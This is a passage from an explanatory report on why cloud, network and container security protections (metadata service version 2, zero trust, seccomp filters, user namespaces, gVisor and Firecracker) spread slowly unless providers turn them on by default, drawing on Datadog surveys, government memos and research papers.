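Amazon could design version 2 once for all its customers, but it had no way of knowing which permissions Capital One's firewall needed. It did offer a tool, Access Advisor, that helps customers find roles with unused permissions, but customers had to consult it and act on the results.

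### The slow spread of version 2

Amazon described version 1 as "fully secure" and left both versions on by default. A server remained exposed to forged requests until its owner turned version 1 off, and few did at first. The table comes from Datadog's annual studies, including Datadog (2023).

| Year | Share of Amazon servers that accepted only version 2 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% |
| 2023 | 21% |
| 2024 | 32% |
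| 2025 | About half |

Datadog's 2026 study does not update the figure.

Much of the growth probably came from Amazon's own changes. In late 2022 it let makers of operating system images require version 2, and did so for its own popular Amazon Linux 2023. InfoQ (2023) reported that new types of server would accept only version 2 unless the customer enabled version 1. In March 2024 Amazon let customers make version 2 the default for all their new servers in a region. That autumn, 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks accepted only version 2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old.

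Old software explains only part of the delay. In 2024 Datadog found that 70% of servers had used nothing but version 2 for two weeks, although only 32% enforced it. The other 38%, which made up more than half of all the servers that still accepted version 1, could apparently have turned it off without breaking anything. A program that runs once a month might still have needed version 1 and been missed in those two weeks, but most of these servers' owners had probably never considered turning it off.

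Tafani-Dereeper notes that new servers often still accepted both versions by default in 2025. Even a setting that requires almost no knowledge of a customer's business can take more than six years to spread if the provider is reluctant to break anything.

### A second login step

Cloud providers were firmer about login security than about least privilege. Datadog found that in October 2023, about 20% of the IAM users who signed in to Amazon's console did so without a second factor, and the figure for Microsoft's equivalent was 21%. The three big providers introduced mandates for a second factor the following year.

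Thefts from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data in the cloud, showed in 2024 what could happen when a safeguard was not the default. The thieves signed in to customers' accounts with stolen passwords, so they did not need to break into Snowflake's own systems. Snowflake offered two-step login but let customers decide whether to use it, and the affected accounts did not require it. Ticketmaster and AT&T were among the victims. That autumn Snowflake made two-step login the default for people using new accounts, and it later announced a phased end to password-only logins for existing ones.

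A provider can impose this rule on everyone because the sign-in check is the same for a payroll clerk and a database engineer. For the same reason, the check doesn't limit what either of them can do after signing in. It also wouldn't have stopped the Capital One theft, because the stolen credentials belonged to a program.

### Keys that nobody removes

Many programs sign in with an access key, a long string of characters that works like a password and does not expire. Developers often accidentally leak these keys when they publish code. Cloud providers now offer temporary credentials to replace them, but the old keys remain. Datadog (2025) found that 59% of the AWS users, 55% of the Google Cloud service accounts and 40% of the applications registered with Microsoft in its sample had a key more than a year old.

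Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (November 2026) reports that the share of AWS users with a key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. On Google Cloud, it rose from about 17% to 29%. Only Microsoft's share has fallen, from a peak of about 17% in 2024 to 13%.

Companies have made more progress with staff logins than with the keys that programs use. In 2026, 63% of organisations signed in to Amazon's console only through single sign-on, which gives staff one central login for many systems, up from 55% in 2024. A company can make that change for all its staff at once. Before deleting an old key, someone has to find out which program uses it, and the person who created it may have left. In 2022, a quarter of AWS users with active keys had one that was over a year old and had gone unused for 30 days. Deleting such a key is probably harmless, but the person who deletes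 it gets the blame if something breaks.

Providers' own defaults can also add to the problem. Microsoft's Azure Foundry, a service for running AI models, generates long-lived keys by default, and Datadog found that 97% of Azure organisations leave this default unchanged. In contrast, 17% of organisations that use Amazon Bedrock, a competing service, use its long-lived keys, and nearly half of those that use Google's Gemini do the same. The Azure figure is not quite comparable because it includes keys that may never be used, whereas the other two count only keys in use. But unused keys are still worth stealing, because thieves resell access to AI models and leave the owner to pay the bill.

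The 97% figure is strong evidence that customers tend to keep a provider's defaults, safe or not. Microsoft could presumably stop generating the keys for new customers as easily as it blocked public access to new storage accounts.

### Roles that are still too broad

Permissions have improved more slowly. In 2024 Datadog classed just over 18% of Amazon servers as over-privileged. Fewer than 1% had full administrator rights, but 17.6% had excessive access to data. Some could, for example, list and read every storage bucket in the account, as Capital One's firewall could in 2019.

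On Google Cloud, 33% of servers had sensitive permissions through a default account that Google supplies, down from 37% in 2023. Of all servers, 13% could edit most of the project they belonged to, and another 20% could read all of their project's stored files. Google offers a setting that stops the default account from receiving such broad permissions automatically, but customers have to turn it on.

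These measures differ mainly in how much someone has to know to set them. Amazon can block public access to new buckets because, as AWS put it, most applications do not need public access. Two-step login and version 2 of the metadata service also suit almost everyone. But no single set of permissions suits both a payroll program and a firewall. A provider can give a new program no permissions, which is safe but leaves the program useless until the customer adds some. Or it can follow Google and give the program enough to work with, but then many customers never remove the excess. Permissions are even harder to set for an AI agent, because it chooses its steps as it goes.

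Datadog classed 18% of Amazon servers as over-privileged in 2024, but it counts only servers whose permissions are dangerous, for example because they expose all the account's data or open a route to administrator rights. A payroll program that could delete the salary files it only needs to read might well not be counted. The other 82% of servers may therefore include many with more access than they need, so comparing them with the 32% that enforced version 2 doesn't show that customers handled the difficult task better than the easy one.

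The rates of change fit the explanation better. Datadog's figures for public Azure storage nearly halved in the year when Microsoft changed the default. Over-broad access on Google Cloud fell by about a tenth in a similar period without a change in the default. This is only one comparison, and the two companies' customers may differ in other ways.

Data perimeters are an intermediate case. A data perimeter is a rule that blocks requests from outside the organisation's own accounts or networks, even if their credentials are valid. Whoever writes it has to know where the organisation's boundary lies, but not what each program does. Such a rule might have stopped someone at home from using the credentials of Capital One's firewall. By Datadog's count, the share of AWS organisations with a data perimeter rose from 40% in 2025 to 55% in 2026. However, that count includes any organisation with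 even one such policy, and most of these policies protect individual buckets. Only 2.3% of organisations wrote the rule into a service control policy, which can cover many accounts.

### Can software work out the right permissions?

If the obstacle is not knowing which permissions a task needs, software might be able to find out by watching what programs do. The tool iamlive identifies the permissions a program needs while developers are still building it. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer and Google's Policy Intelligence compare the permissions a running program holds with those it has used, and suggest a tighter policy. If such tools were reliable, a provider could apply them to every account and make least privilege a default.

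Tools that suggest removing unused permissions work best for programs that do the same thing every day. Suppose a payroll program has 40 permissions and has used six of them in the past 90 days. The tool suggests removing the other 34. Of these, 33 are unnecessary, but one lets the program produce tax statements every January. If the company accepts the suggestion in October, the statements will fail three months later. Tracking use for a full year would avoid the mistake but leave the 33 unnecessary permissions in place until then.

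A record of the permissions a program has used is also an imperfect guide to the ones it needs. A badly written program that copies a whole bucket to read one file will appear to need access to the whole bucket. If an attacker is already using the role, the tool will count the attacker's activity as part of the program's normal work.

There is little evidence that these tools have changed much. Access Advisor was available before the Capital One breach, but the firewall's role was still too broad. In January 2024 Google restricted Policy Intelligence to customers that use Security Command Center across their whole organisation, so many customers lost access. Over-privileged servers became somewhat less common on Amazon and Google between 2023 and 2024. The tools may have contributed, but Datadog does not report how many of its customers use them.

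A provider could go further and remove unused permissions automatically, restoring any that a customer asks for. Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning favours this, because if a permission is removed wrongly, someone will be refused access and notice. But that might happen at a bad time, such as payday, and the customer would blame the provider. If the provider leaves a broad role in place and a thief uses it, the provider can say that the customer set it up wrongly, as Amazon did after the Capital One breach. As long as providers can say this, they have good reason to suggest tighter permissions and leave the decision to the customer.

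## How did zero trust go from an analyst's proposal to a government requirement?

Excessive permissions do the most harm when nobody checks who is using them. For decades, most organisations checked only once, at the edge of their network. Zero trust checks every request instead. A group of corporate security chiefs argued for the change in the early 2000s, an industry analyst named it in 2010, and the US government ordered its agencies to adopt it in 2021. In August 2026, most large civilian agencies still lacked a plan that fully followed the government's guidance.

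### One login and 60,000 servers

In the older design, a firewall separates a company's internal network from the internet. Staff outside the office connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that puts their computer on the internal network. Most systems on that network treat anyone who can reach them as authorized.

Paul Simmonds, a former security chief at the drug maker AstraZeneca, explained the flaw in an interview with Richards in *The walls of Jericho*. A username and password show only that someone "might be Paul Simmonds". The company's central login system accepts them and identifies him as Simmonds to 60,000 servers, which cannot apply any further checks. The check is the same whether he wants Thursday's canteen menu or the financial results due out on Friday.

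A thief who steals a user's password gets the same access as the user. Even if the first computer the thief breaks into holds nothing valuable, he can use it to reach others. Security engineers call this lateral movement.

This design gets riskier as an organisation grows. Suppose each employee has a one in 10,000 chance of having a password stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one employee's password is stolen that year is about 10% in a company of 1,000 people and 63% in a company of 10,000.

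### The Jericho Forum and Forrester

Simmonds co-founded the Jericho Forum, a group of security chiefs from large companies, to argue that firewalls no longer marked a useful boundary. He dates its founding to 2002, while NIST credits it with publicising the idea in 2004. The members' complaint was partly commercial, because firewalls got in the way of running joint ventures and dealing directly with customers online. Staff were also carrying data out of the building on laptops. Security vendors responded by offering bigger and more expensive firewalls.

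The Jericho Forum wanted every system to be able to protect itself, with shared services to handle identity and permissions (*The Jericho Forum*, 2005). In 2007 it listed 11 "commandments". One was that every device must be able to maintain its security policy on an untrusted network. Another was that data must be appropriately secured by default, and that "removing the default must be a conscious act".

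Simmonds said the forum closed after ten years because the industry now agreed with it. But in the same interview he described the 60,000 trusting servers as a current problem. Companies had accepted the forum's argument but had not finished rebuilding their networks.

John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, is usually credited with the name "zero trust" (ISC2, *15 Years of Zero Trust*, 2025). His *No More Chewy Centers* (2010) compared corporate networks to an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft centre. He wanted organisations to secure every connection wherever it came from, give people only the access their jobs required, and inspect and log all traffic, including internal traffic.

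Kindervag's main example was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. Cummings had access to clients' passwords, and a crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had set up let the ring keep downloading reports until 2002, when Ford's credit company noticed. The thieves took about 30,000 identities and at least $2.7 million.

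A firewall does little to stop someone with valid passwords. But changing the passwords when Cummings left might also have stopped the theft, so the case is better evidence for Kindervag's call for monitoring than for redesigning the whole network.

Forrester also proposed the model to NIST in a written submission, but the first well-documented large zero trust system came from a company that had been attacked.

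### How Google checks a request

According to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, Google began redesigning access to its internal software after Aurora, the Chinese attack of 2009–10 that also preceded Gmail's switch to encryption. Google called the new system BeyondCorp. Ward (2014) explained in *BeyondCorp* that an attacker who gets through a perimeter has relatively easy access to everything behind it. Google therefore set out to move its internal applications onto the internet and stop giving its own network special treatment.

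Suppose a Google accountant opens the company's billing system from a café. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes the parts that would handle her request.

1. *Device check.* An inventory has already gathered data about her laptop from more than 15 sources. Software uses the data to assign the laptop a trust tier. A high tier might require an encrypted disk, the latest security patches and records that agree with one another.
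2. *Device identity.* Her request reaches a gateway, and the laptop presents a certificate that identifies it. If someone has copied the certificate to another machine, other details will not match, and the system lowers the trust tier.
3. *Identity check.* She signs in. The rules for the billing system may require a second factor at that moment.
4. *Access decision.* A central engine compares the laptop's tier and her credentials with those rules, and returns a yes or a no.
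5. *Enforcement.* The gateway opens the connection or refuses it. A yes covers the billing system only, and other applications have their own rules.

Software Engineering Daily's *Google BeyondCorp* (2018) explains that a Google employee would go through the same gateway at her desk as she would outside the office. If her laptop lacked a minor patch, she might lose access to some applications. If it lacked a critical one, she might reach only the services that could repair it. Google could block a stolen laptop from everything. These changes to access typically took effect in less than a second.

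A thief who had only an employee's password would not get access, because an unknown computer has no trust tier. Someone who stole her laptop while she was signed in might have access until she reported it missing or the system asked for proof that she was present. Google asks for that proof more often on devices that can reach more sensitive data.

### Moving staff off the old network

Google needed to make this change without stopping people from working. Osborn and colleagues first simulated the new rules on real traffic to see what would break. They found that some services Google had supposedly shut down were still running. When a service couldn't meet the new rules, Google granted an exception with a named owner and an expiry date. Google also built a separate network with the new restrictions, because blocking old servers one by one would have been riskier and harder to coordinate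 (Peck, 2017).

Google withdrew VPN access in a similar way. Software identified employees who had not used the VPN in the past 45 days for anything that BeyondCorp did not support (Escobedo 2017). It emailed them that their access would end in 30 days, reminded them a week beforehand, and then removed their access unless they had used the VPN for an unsupported service in the meantime.

This is the automatic removal of unused permissions that cloud providers have been reluctant to impose. Google was in an easier position because it could see which services its staff used, and it would both benefit from the better security and have to deal with any disruption.

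The system could still lock someone out because of a typing error in the inventory or a part swapped between two laptops during a repair. As exceptions accumulated, it became harder to explain why the system had refused a request. Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN, improve security* dates the start of the project to 2010, so the company was still moving people off the VPN about seven years later. Few organisations have as many engineers to assign to such work.

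### Two checkpoints

NIST turned the idea into general guidance in 2020. Its *Zero Trust Architecture* separates a *policy decision point*, which evaluates each request, from a *policy enforcement point*, which allows or blocks it. In BeyondCorp, the central engine is the decision point and the gateway is the enforcement point. The decision depends on how certain the requester's identity is, whether that person or program may use the resource, and whether the device is secure. It can also depend on time and location.

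The guidance applies to programs as well as people, so an AI agent's requests could pass through the same two points. But these checks don't reveal why the agent is asking, so they would not stop a misled agent from making a payment it is allowed to make.

The decision point also becomes an obvious target, because an attacker who controls it can approve any request. NIST lists its subversion among the threats.

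NIST described zero trust as a set of principles rather than a single design, and expected most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and older perimeter security. This made the guidance usable for organisations with a lot of old software, but left no clear point at which the work was finished.

### From two breaches to an executive order

Attackers used a contractor's credentials to get into the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, and stole background-check records on about 21.5 million people. A House committee's 2016 report on the breach recommended that federal agencies move towards zero trust. The recommendation was not binding, and nearly five years passed before a president ordered agencies to plan for it.

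In December 2020, investigators revealed that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to network-management software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company. Federal agencies had installed the updates themselves, so the code entered their network perimeters as part of a trusted product.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 the following May. It gave agencies 60 days to develop plans for zero trust, according to GovWin's *OMB Puts Federal Agencies on the Path to Zero Trust Cybersecurity* (2022).

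The SolarWinds attack exposed the weakness of perimeter security, but it also pointed to a limit of zero trust. In some networks, the attackers forged the digital tokens that prove a user has signed in. A decision point that accepts a forged token will approve the attacker's request, no matter how often it checks.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into detailed tasks in a January 2022 memorandum. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) notes that a draft had appeared in September 2021, before Log4j, a flaw in widely used logging software, became public that December. TechRadar's *White House tells agencies to sign up to zero trust* links the memorandum to Log4j, which may have added urgency but cannot have started the policy.

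The SolarWinds breach is a more likely trigger, though it does not explain why the government chose zero trust as the remedy. The Jericho Forum, Forrester, Google and NIST had already worked out much of the design. After the OPM breach there was also a recommendation to adopt zero trust, but NIST had not yet published the guidance that was available by the time of SolarWinds.

### What the memorandum demanded

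OMB's *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (M-22-09, 2022) gave agencies 30 days to name someone to lead the work and 60 days to submit a plan. Agencies had to meet its main goals by 30 September 2024, the end of the fiscal year. The table lists some of the memo's requirements. The checks in the last column are illustrations and do not come from OMB.

| Area | What agencies had to do | How someone could check |
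|---|---|---|
| Staff logins | Use a second factor that resists phishing, and stop accepting codes sent by text message for routine access | Try to sign in with a texted code |
| Passwords | Drop rules requiring special characters or regular changes within a year | Look at the password settings |
| Devices | Consider at least one fact about the device when granting access | Try an unregistered computer |
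| Encryption | Use HTTPS for all web traffic, including internal traffic | Scan the internal sites |
| Applications | Make at least one suitable internal system fully usable over the internet within a year | Open it from a home connection |
| Isolation | Submit a plan for separating applications from one another | Read the plan |

The rule on second factors was stricter than the mandates that cloud providers introduced later. A fake website can collect a texted code and pass it to the real site. A security key that follows the Web Authentication standard will not work on the fake site, because the key's response is tied to the real site's address.

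An agency can safely put an internal system on the internet only if the system doesn't depend on the surrounding network for protection, so requiring agencies to do this tested the zero trust design itself. The system had to require a login, hold information of at least moderate sensitivity by federal standards, and work without a VPN. Each agency needed to move only one system, even if it had hundreds.

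OMB was much less demanding about isolation, which does the most to limit lateral movement. Agencies had to describe how they planned to separate their applications, and they could choose from several approaches. Separating applications is hard because someone has to know which ones need to communicate, and the same problem keeps cloud permissions too broad.

The government also had limited means of enforcing the deadline. For the first two years, agencies had to pay for the work from their own budgets or seek money from sources such as the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal computer systems. OMB and the national cyber director then reviewed agencies' 2024 funding requests against the policy, as Forrester's *US Federal Government Continues Cybersecurity Leadership With New OMB Memo* explains. Budget reviews put some pressure on an agency, but they don't threaten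 to cut it off from its users the way Chrome can cut off a website with an untrusted certificate.

### What the 2026 audit measured

Later executive orders changed other parts of federal cybersecurity policy more than they changed zero trust. In January 2025, Biden added requirements in Executive Order 14144. That June, President Trump's Executive Order 14306 removed some of them, including a plan for software suppliers to send the government evidence of secure development. The zero trust programme remained in place, and federal auditors were still using OMB's guidance as a benchmark in 2026.

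The latest official figures come from *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), published on 18 November by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report examined 22 large civilian agencies, almost all of which had a zero trust plan. But as of August 2026, nearly two years after OMB's deadline, only five had fully addressed the selected OMB and NIST guidance in their planning. Officials at the other 17 gave many reasons, including shortages of staff and money.

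GAO made 40 recommendations to those 17 agencies. Thirteen agreed with them, and four neither agreed nor disagreed.

The audit assessed plans, so the five agencies had not necessarily finished installing anything. Agencies with incomplete plans may still have changed many of their systems, and GAO noted that agencies were continuing to put zero trust measures in place while their plans fell short. The count therefore does not show how many federal systems check every request, or how far a thief with one stolen login could get.

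This distinction is easy to lose. GAO had assessed planning, but the headline of Bracken (2026), *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, suggests working systems. The article names the five as the Social Security Administration, the General Services Administration, and the departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs.

OMB's goal was also modest. It wanted agencies to reach a shared baseline of "early zero trust maturity", so an agency that met every goal on time would still have had much left to do.

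OMB's deadline did not apply to private companies in general. Some took an interest early, including FCC Group, a Spanish construction company with 93,000 employees, according to SC Media. Forrester still recommends zero trust, but its *A Look Back At Zero Trust* acknowledges that many organisations consider it too hard, slow or expensive.

Surveys of companies use an even looser measure. Both Google and a firm that has put one application behind a gateway could truthfully say that they have begun to implement zero trust. A figure that combines them would show how many firms have started, but little about how much of their old networks is still open to anyone inside.

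### Is it a design or a marketing label?

Critics argue that vendors have turned zero trust into a label for products they already sold, and that an organisation can claim to comply without changing its design. Kindervag's own work shows how the label could spread. In *Build Security Into Your Network's DNA*, Kindervag (2010) said that nobody could simply buy a zero trust network, but he also named five companies with products "poised to function" as the gateway at the centre of such a network. Palo Alto Networks, one of the five, hosts copies of both of his 2010 reports on its website.

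Analysts often discuss products, so Kindervag's doing so is not evidence that he wanted to sell firewalls. He told SC Media that zero trust was neither a single solution nor a one-time project, and that the most important step, getting security staff to stop using the word "trust" about networks, was free. But he couldn't prevent vendors from using his term. NIST later listed the lack of common terms for design, planning and procurement as an obstacle to zero trust. Without agreed terms, a customer cannot easily show that a product sold as zero trust falls short.

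OMB's memorandum answers part of this criticism well, because some of its requirements have yes-or-no answers, such as whether an agency accepts texted codes or whether an internal site uses HTTPS. An agency cannot meet these requirements by renaming its firewall. The requirement to open an internal system to the internet goes further, because the agency must show that at least one application can work without the protection of a private network.

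The criticism is stronger where the memorandum asks for a plan. An agency could improve its logins, encrypt its traffic and move one application, but leave its other applications on a network where a compromised computer can still reach them. These changes would improve security, especially against stolen passwords, but much of the old design would remain.

A more direct test would be to give a hired tester one ordinary employee's account and laptop and count the systems the tester could enter. In the network Simmonds described, the count might be close to 60,000. OMB requires agencies to have outside specialists test their applications, but testing each one for flaws does not show how many systems a single employee's account and laptop can reach.

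## How did container isolation come to be on by default, and what is still off?

Containers limit what a program can reach on a computer it may share with dozens of others, whereas zero trust limits which systems an intruder can reach over a network. Some container isolation has always been on, because a container can't exist without it. Most of the stronger settings can break existing software, and in 2026 many are still off by default.

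### What separates a container from its host

Suppose a server runs two programs in separate containers, a web shop and a photo resizer that accepts uploads from strangers. Three Linux kernel features keep the programs apart.

*Namespaces* limit what a program can see. The photo resizer gets its own file tree, network connections and list of running processes, and the web shop doesn't appear in any of them.

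*Control groups* limit how much of a machine's resources a program can use. An administrator can limit the photo resizer to one gigabyte of memory, for example, so that an enormous image cannot leave the shop without enough.

*Seccomp filters* limit which system calls a program can make. System calls are the kernel functions that programs use to open a file or send data over a network, for example, and Linux has more than 300 of them. The photo resizer needs to open files but never to reboot the server, so a filter can refuse the reboot call.

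Linux also divides the unrestricted powers of root, the administrator account, into units called capabilities. One lets a program change the system clock, and another lets it build raw network packets. A container can hold some capabilities without the rest.

One kernel applies all these rules to every container on the server. Lacasse noted in *Open-sourcing gVisor, a sandboxed container runtime* (2018) that a program in an ordinary container makes its system calls directly to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let an attacker escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from the host. But each extra kernel uses memory and takes time to start.

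### Docker's root account and its filter

A developer packages a program as an image, and Docker, the tool that made containers popular, runs the image as a container. If the developer does not name a user account in the image's build file, the program runs as root. That was true of Docker's early containers, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes the same default today. The paper describes running as root as a mild flaw on its own but a serious one in a program that handles content from strangers, as the photo resizer does. An attacker who exploits a bug in such a program gets full control of the container and possibly a route to the host.

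In 2016 Docker began applying a seccomp filter by default. The filter allows only the system calls on a list, which blocks about 44 of the 300 or more. Docker calls it "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility". The blocked calls include those for rebooting the host, mounting disks and loading code into the kernel. Hardly any ordinary program needs them, so Docker could choose one list for everyone without knowing what their programs did.

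Docker can also tighten the list when attackers find new methods. It now blocks io_uring, a fast way for programs to read and write data, because flaws in it allowed escapes from containers. In response to the kernel flaw CVE-2026-31431, Docker blocked containers' access to part of the kernel's cryptography code. Users who keep the default filter get these changes when they update Docker.

### Why Kubernetes leaves the filter off

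Many organisations run their containers with Kubernetes, an open-source system that manages them across many servers. Kubernetes does not apply the filter unless someone configures it to. So the filter is on when a developer tests the photo resizer with Docker on a laptop, but normally off once the company moves the program to Kubernetes.

Kubernetes' *KEP-2413* (2021) proposed to change this by filtering every program's system calls by default. It identified the main risk as breaking programs that had always run without a filter. Kubernetes (2021) therefore advised administrators to check which system calls their programs made before turning the filter on. Kubernetes declared the feature stable in version 1.27, but only as an option. The proposal specifies that "No default profile will be applied unless configured."

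The filter is on by default in Docker but only recommended in Kubernetes. The Center for Internet Security tells administrators to turn it on in a security checklist item, which Tenable publishes as *4.2.14 Ensure that the --seccomp-default parameter is set to true*. According to the Kubernetes documentation, even when the filter is on, it never applies to "privileged" containers, which have nearly the same access to the server as programs outside any container.

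Outdated software explains little of this. Datadog's *A 2025 look at real-world Kubernetes version adoption* (2025) found that 97% of its customers' Kubernetes hosts ran version 1.28 or later, so the option was available on almost all of them. Turning it on takes one setting per node, but a company with 200 programs would first have to test them all, for protection against an attack that might never come.

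### Controlling the cluster

Role-based access control determines which people and programs can send commands to a Kubernetes cluster, the group of nodes that Kubernetes manages. The usual installation tools and cloud services turn it on by default, and a new program's account starts with almost no permissions. The customer must still decide how much access to grant, and *KubeFence* (2025) notes that good practice in this area still relies on manual work.

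Broad permissions can make an escape from one container much worse. *KubeCap* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on operators, which are programs that manage other programs in a cluster. An attacker who escapes onto a node can take over an operator running there. If the operator has excessive permissions, the attacker can use them to start containers on other nodes and spread through the whole cluster.

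Pod Security Policy was an optional Kubernetes feature that could block pods with dangerous settings, such as privileged mode. Administrators found it confusing, and the project removed it. Its replacement, Pod Security Admission, has three levels: privileged, baseline and restricted. Restricted, the strictest, requires programs to run without root and with a seccomp filter. Pod Security Admission is built in, but its default level is privileged, which blocks nothing. An administrator has to choose a stricter level for each part of the cluster or change the default.

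### The runC flaw

Docker, Kubernetes and most similar systems start containers with a small program called runC. In February 2019, Aleksa Sarai, one of runC's maintainers, disclosed that a malicious container could overwrite the host's copy of runC and so run code as root on the host (Sarai, 2019, *CVE-2019-5736*). He released a patch with the announcement. He also found a similar flaw in LXC, a separate container system, and thought it quite likely that most others were vulnerable.

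The error was in runC, but the shared kernel made it much more dangerous. The kernel treats root inside an ordinary container as the same user as root on the host. Other restrictions normally keep a container from using that identity outside, but the runC error gave it a way around them. The default policy of AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what each program may do, did not block the attack.

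Correct use of user namespaces did block it. A user namespace gives a program different identities inside and outside its container. For example, root in the container could be user 100,000 on the host, an account that owns nothing there, so a program that escapes has few privileges.

### Ten years to add user namespaces

Kubernetes developers first proposed support for user namespaces about ten years before finishing it. Kubernetes (2026) announced the final version in April, more than seven years after Sarai showed what user namespaces could prevent.

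File ownership was one of the main obstacles. If a container's root user became user 100,000 outside the container, it could no longer open files that belonged to the real root. Kubernetes had to change the owner of every file in any storage attached to the pod, which made pods with many files very slow to start. Later versions of Linux can translate the owners as they attach the storage, which is instant and leaves the files on disk unchanged.

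User namespaces are still off by default in Kubernetes. To turn them on, whoever configures a pod has to add the line `hostUsers: false`, but the container's image does not have to change. Some pods cannot use the feature, and *KEP-5607* proposes to extend it to those that share the host's network.

A related project would let the Kubernetes software on each node run without root. It began as an experiment in 2018 and reached beta in September, according to Kubernetes (2026).

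| Protection | What an ordinary user gets in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Namespaces for processes, files and network | On in every normal container |
| Control groups | On, but with no limit on memory or processor time until someone sets one |
| Seccomp filter | On in Docker, off in Kubernetes |
| Running without root | Off unless the image or the pod's settings name another user |
| Role-based access control | On in the usual Kubernetes installations |
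| Pod Security Admission | Built into Kubernetes, but blocks nothing at first |
| User namespaces | Available, but off |

Some suppliers of Kubernetes set stricter defaults of their own.

### Why Google and Amazon added stronger isolation

A container escape is a greater threat to cloud providers than to most of their customers. A company that runs only its own programs on a server already trusts them to some extent, but a provider may run code on the same machines from thousands of strangers, any of whom could be an attacker. gVisor (2019) gives the example of a service that hosts different customers' containers side by side.

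Google developed gVisor to put a second kernel between the code in a container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program without special privileges and handles the container's system calls itself, so far fewer reach the host's kernel. At its release in 2018, gVisor supported about 200 system calls, and some programs would not run on it. It also slows down programs that make many system calls.

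An attacker could exploit a 2020 flaw in the Linux kernel from a container that had the capability to construct raw network packets, which Docker grants by default. Brewer (2020), in *gVisor*, reported that containers inside gVisor were safe because it has its own networking code and never used the faulty part of Linux. Brewer is a vice president at Google Cloud, so he had an interest in saying this, but the explanation follows from how gVisor works.

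Brewer also explained that customers of services such as Cloud Run and App Engine got this protection automatically, while customers of Google's Kubernetes service had to turn gVisor on. Google had built gVisor into Cloud Run and App Engine, which run customers' code on servers that Google manages. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* still presents gVisor as a choice for Kubernetes customers. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* now also promotes it for running AI agents.

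So Google turned the software on by default where unrelated customers' code shared its servers, but left it optional where a customer's containers were mostly a risk to one another. Compatibility may also have played a part, because Kubernetes customers run a wider range of software, including network tools that need unusual access to the host.

Amazon faced the same problem with AWS Lambda, which runs short pieces of customers' code, called functions, on demand. At its launch in 2014, Lambda separated customers with virtual machines and used containers only to separate the same customer's functions. AWS's *Firecracker* (2018) acknowledges that this design met the company's security goals but forced compromises in how it ran the service. Even a customer with a few small functions needed a whole virtual machine.

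*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the AWS program that made virtual machines light enough for this work. The program leaves out what Lambda does not need, such as support for screens and USB devices. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) gives its size as 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a common general-purpose alternative.

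Firecracker could start a virtual machine in as little as 125 milliseconds, measured from the request to the start of the first program inside. A large system would take longer to be ready, but the difference from ordinary cloud virtual machines was still substantial. In a blog post, *Firecracker* (2021), a developer who wanted to give visitors a virtual machine at the click of a button found that ordinary ones took about a minute.

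Memory mattered as much as speed. In 2018, AWS put Firecracker's overhead at about 5 MB per virtual machine. A summary of the 2020 paper *Firecracker* gives about 3 MB, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. A server with one terabyte of memory can hold 8,192 functions that use 128 MB each. If every function had its own virtual machine, the server could hold 4,048 with QEMU and 8,004 with Firecracker. Firecracker read and wrote to disk much more slowly than the underlying hardware, but this matters less for short functions.

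AWS was already paying to isolate its customers before Firecracker existed, because it considered isolation worthwhile. Firecracker lowered the cost, which made it practical to give every function its own kernel and still fill each server. AWS then moved Lambda's customers to the new system without requiring any work from them.

AWS also runs Firecracker itself inside control groups and a seccomp filter that permits only a very short list of system calls. AWS can restrict the calls this tightly because it wrote Firecracker and knows which ones it makes, whereas Kubernetes developers don't know which calls their users' programs make.

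AWS blamed a bad setting in Capital One's firewall in 2019, but it could hardly blame the victim's settings if one Lambda customer's code read another's data. AWS itself would lose trust, so the mismatch of incentives that Anderson described largely disappears.

### How many containers still run as root

The available figures measure different things, and none is a complete count. Sysdig (2022), which sells container security tools, reported that 76% of its customers' containers ran as root, 31% more than the year before.

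Fairwinds' *Kubernetes Benchmark Report* (2024) covered more than 330,000 workloads at hundreds of organisations and counted those allowed to run as root, whether or not they did. In 2023, 30% of the organisations allowed root for at least 71% of their workloads, down from 44% a year earlier. But the share that removed risky capabilities fell from 42% in 2021 to 21% in 2023. Fairwinds sells Kubernetes services and its sample may have changed between years, so neither trend is certain.

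Liu and colleagues examined the published configuration files of 150 open-source Kubernetes projects. About 75% did not mention capabilities, which left their containers with whatever the container software granted by default. About 19% removed every capability, which is the recommended starting point. The study covers only the settings developers publish, and companies may configure the software more strictly when they install it.

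The researchers also built a tool that identifies which capabilities a program needs. On ten projects, it found that an average of 55% of the capabilities were unnecessary. Unlike the cloud tools that monitor what a program does, it analyzes the source code, so it could detect a task that runs only once a year. But it needs access to that code, and all ten projects were written in the same programming language.

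Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, scanned 52,895 images from Docker's public library, chosen for how widely people use them. They found at least one misconfiguration in 98%, though the checks cover minor omissions, such as a missing health check, as well as more serious problems, such as running as root. The study also found that scanners often disagree. All three scanners agreed on only 2.7% of the distinct software vulnerabilities they reported.

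### What vendors would and would not turn on

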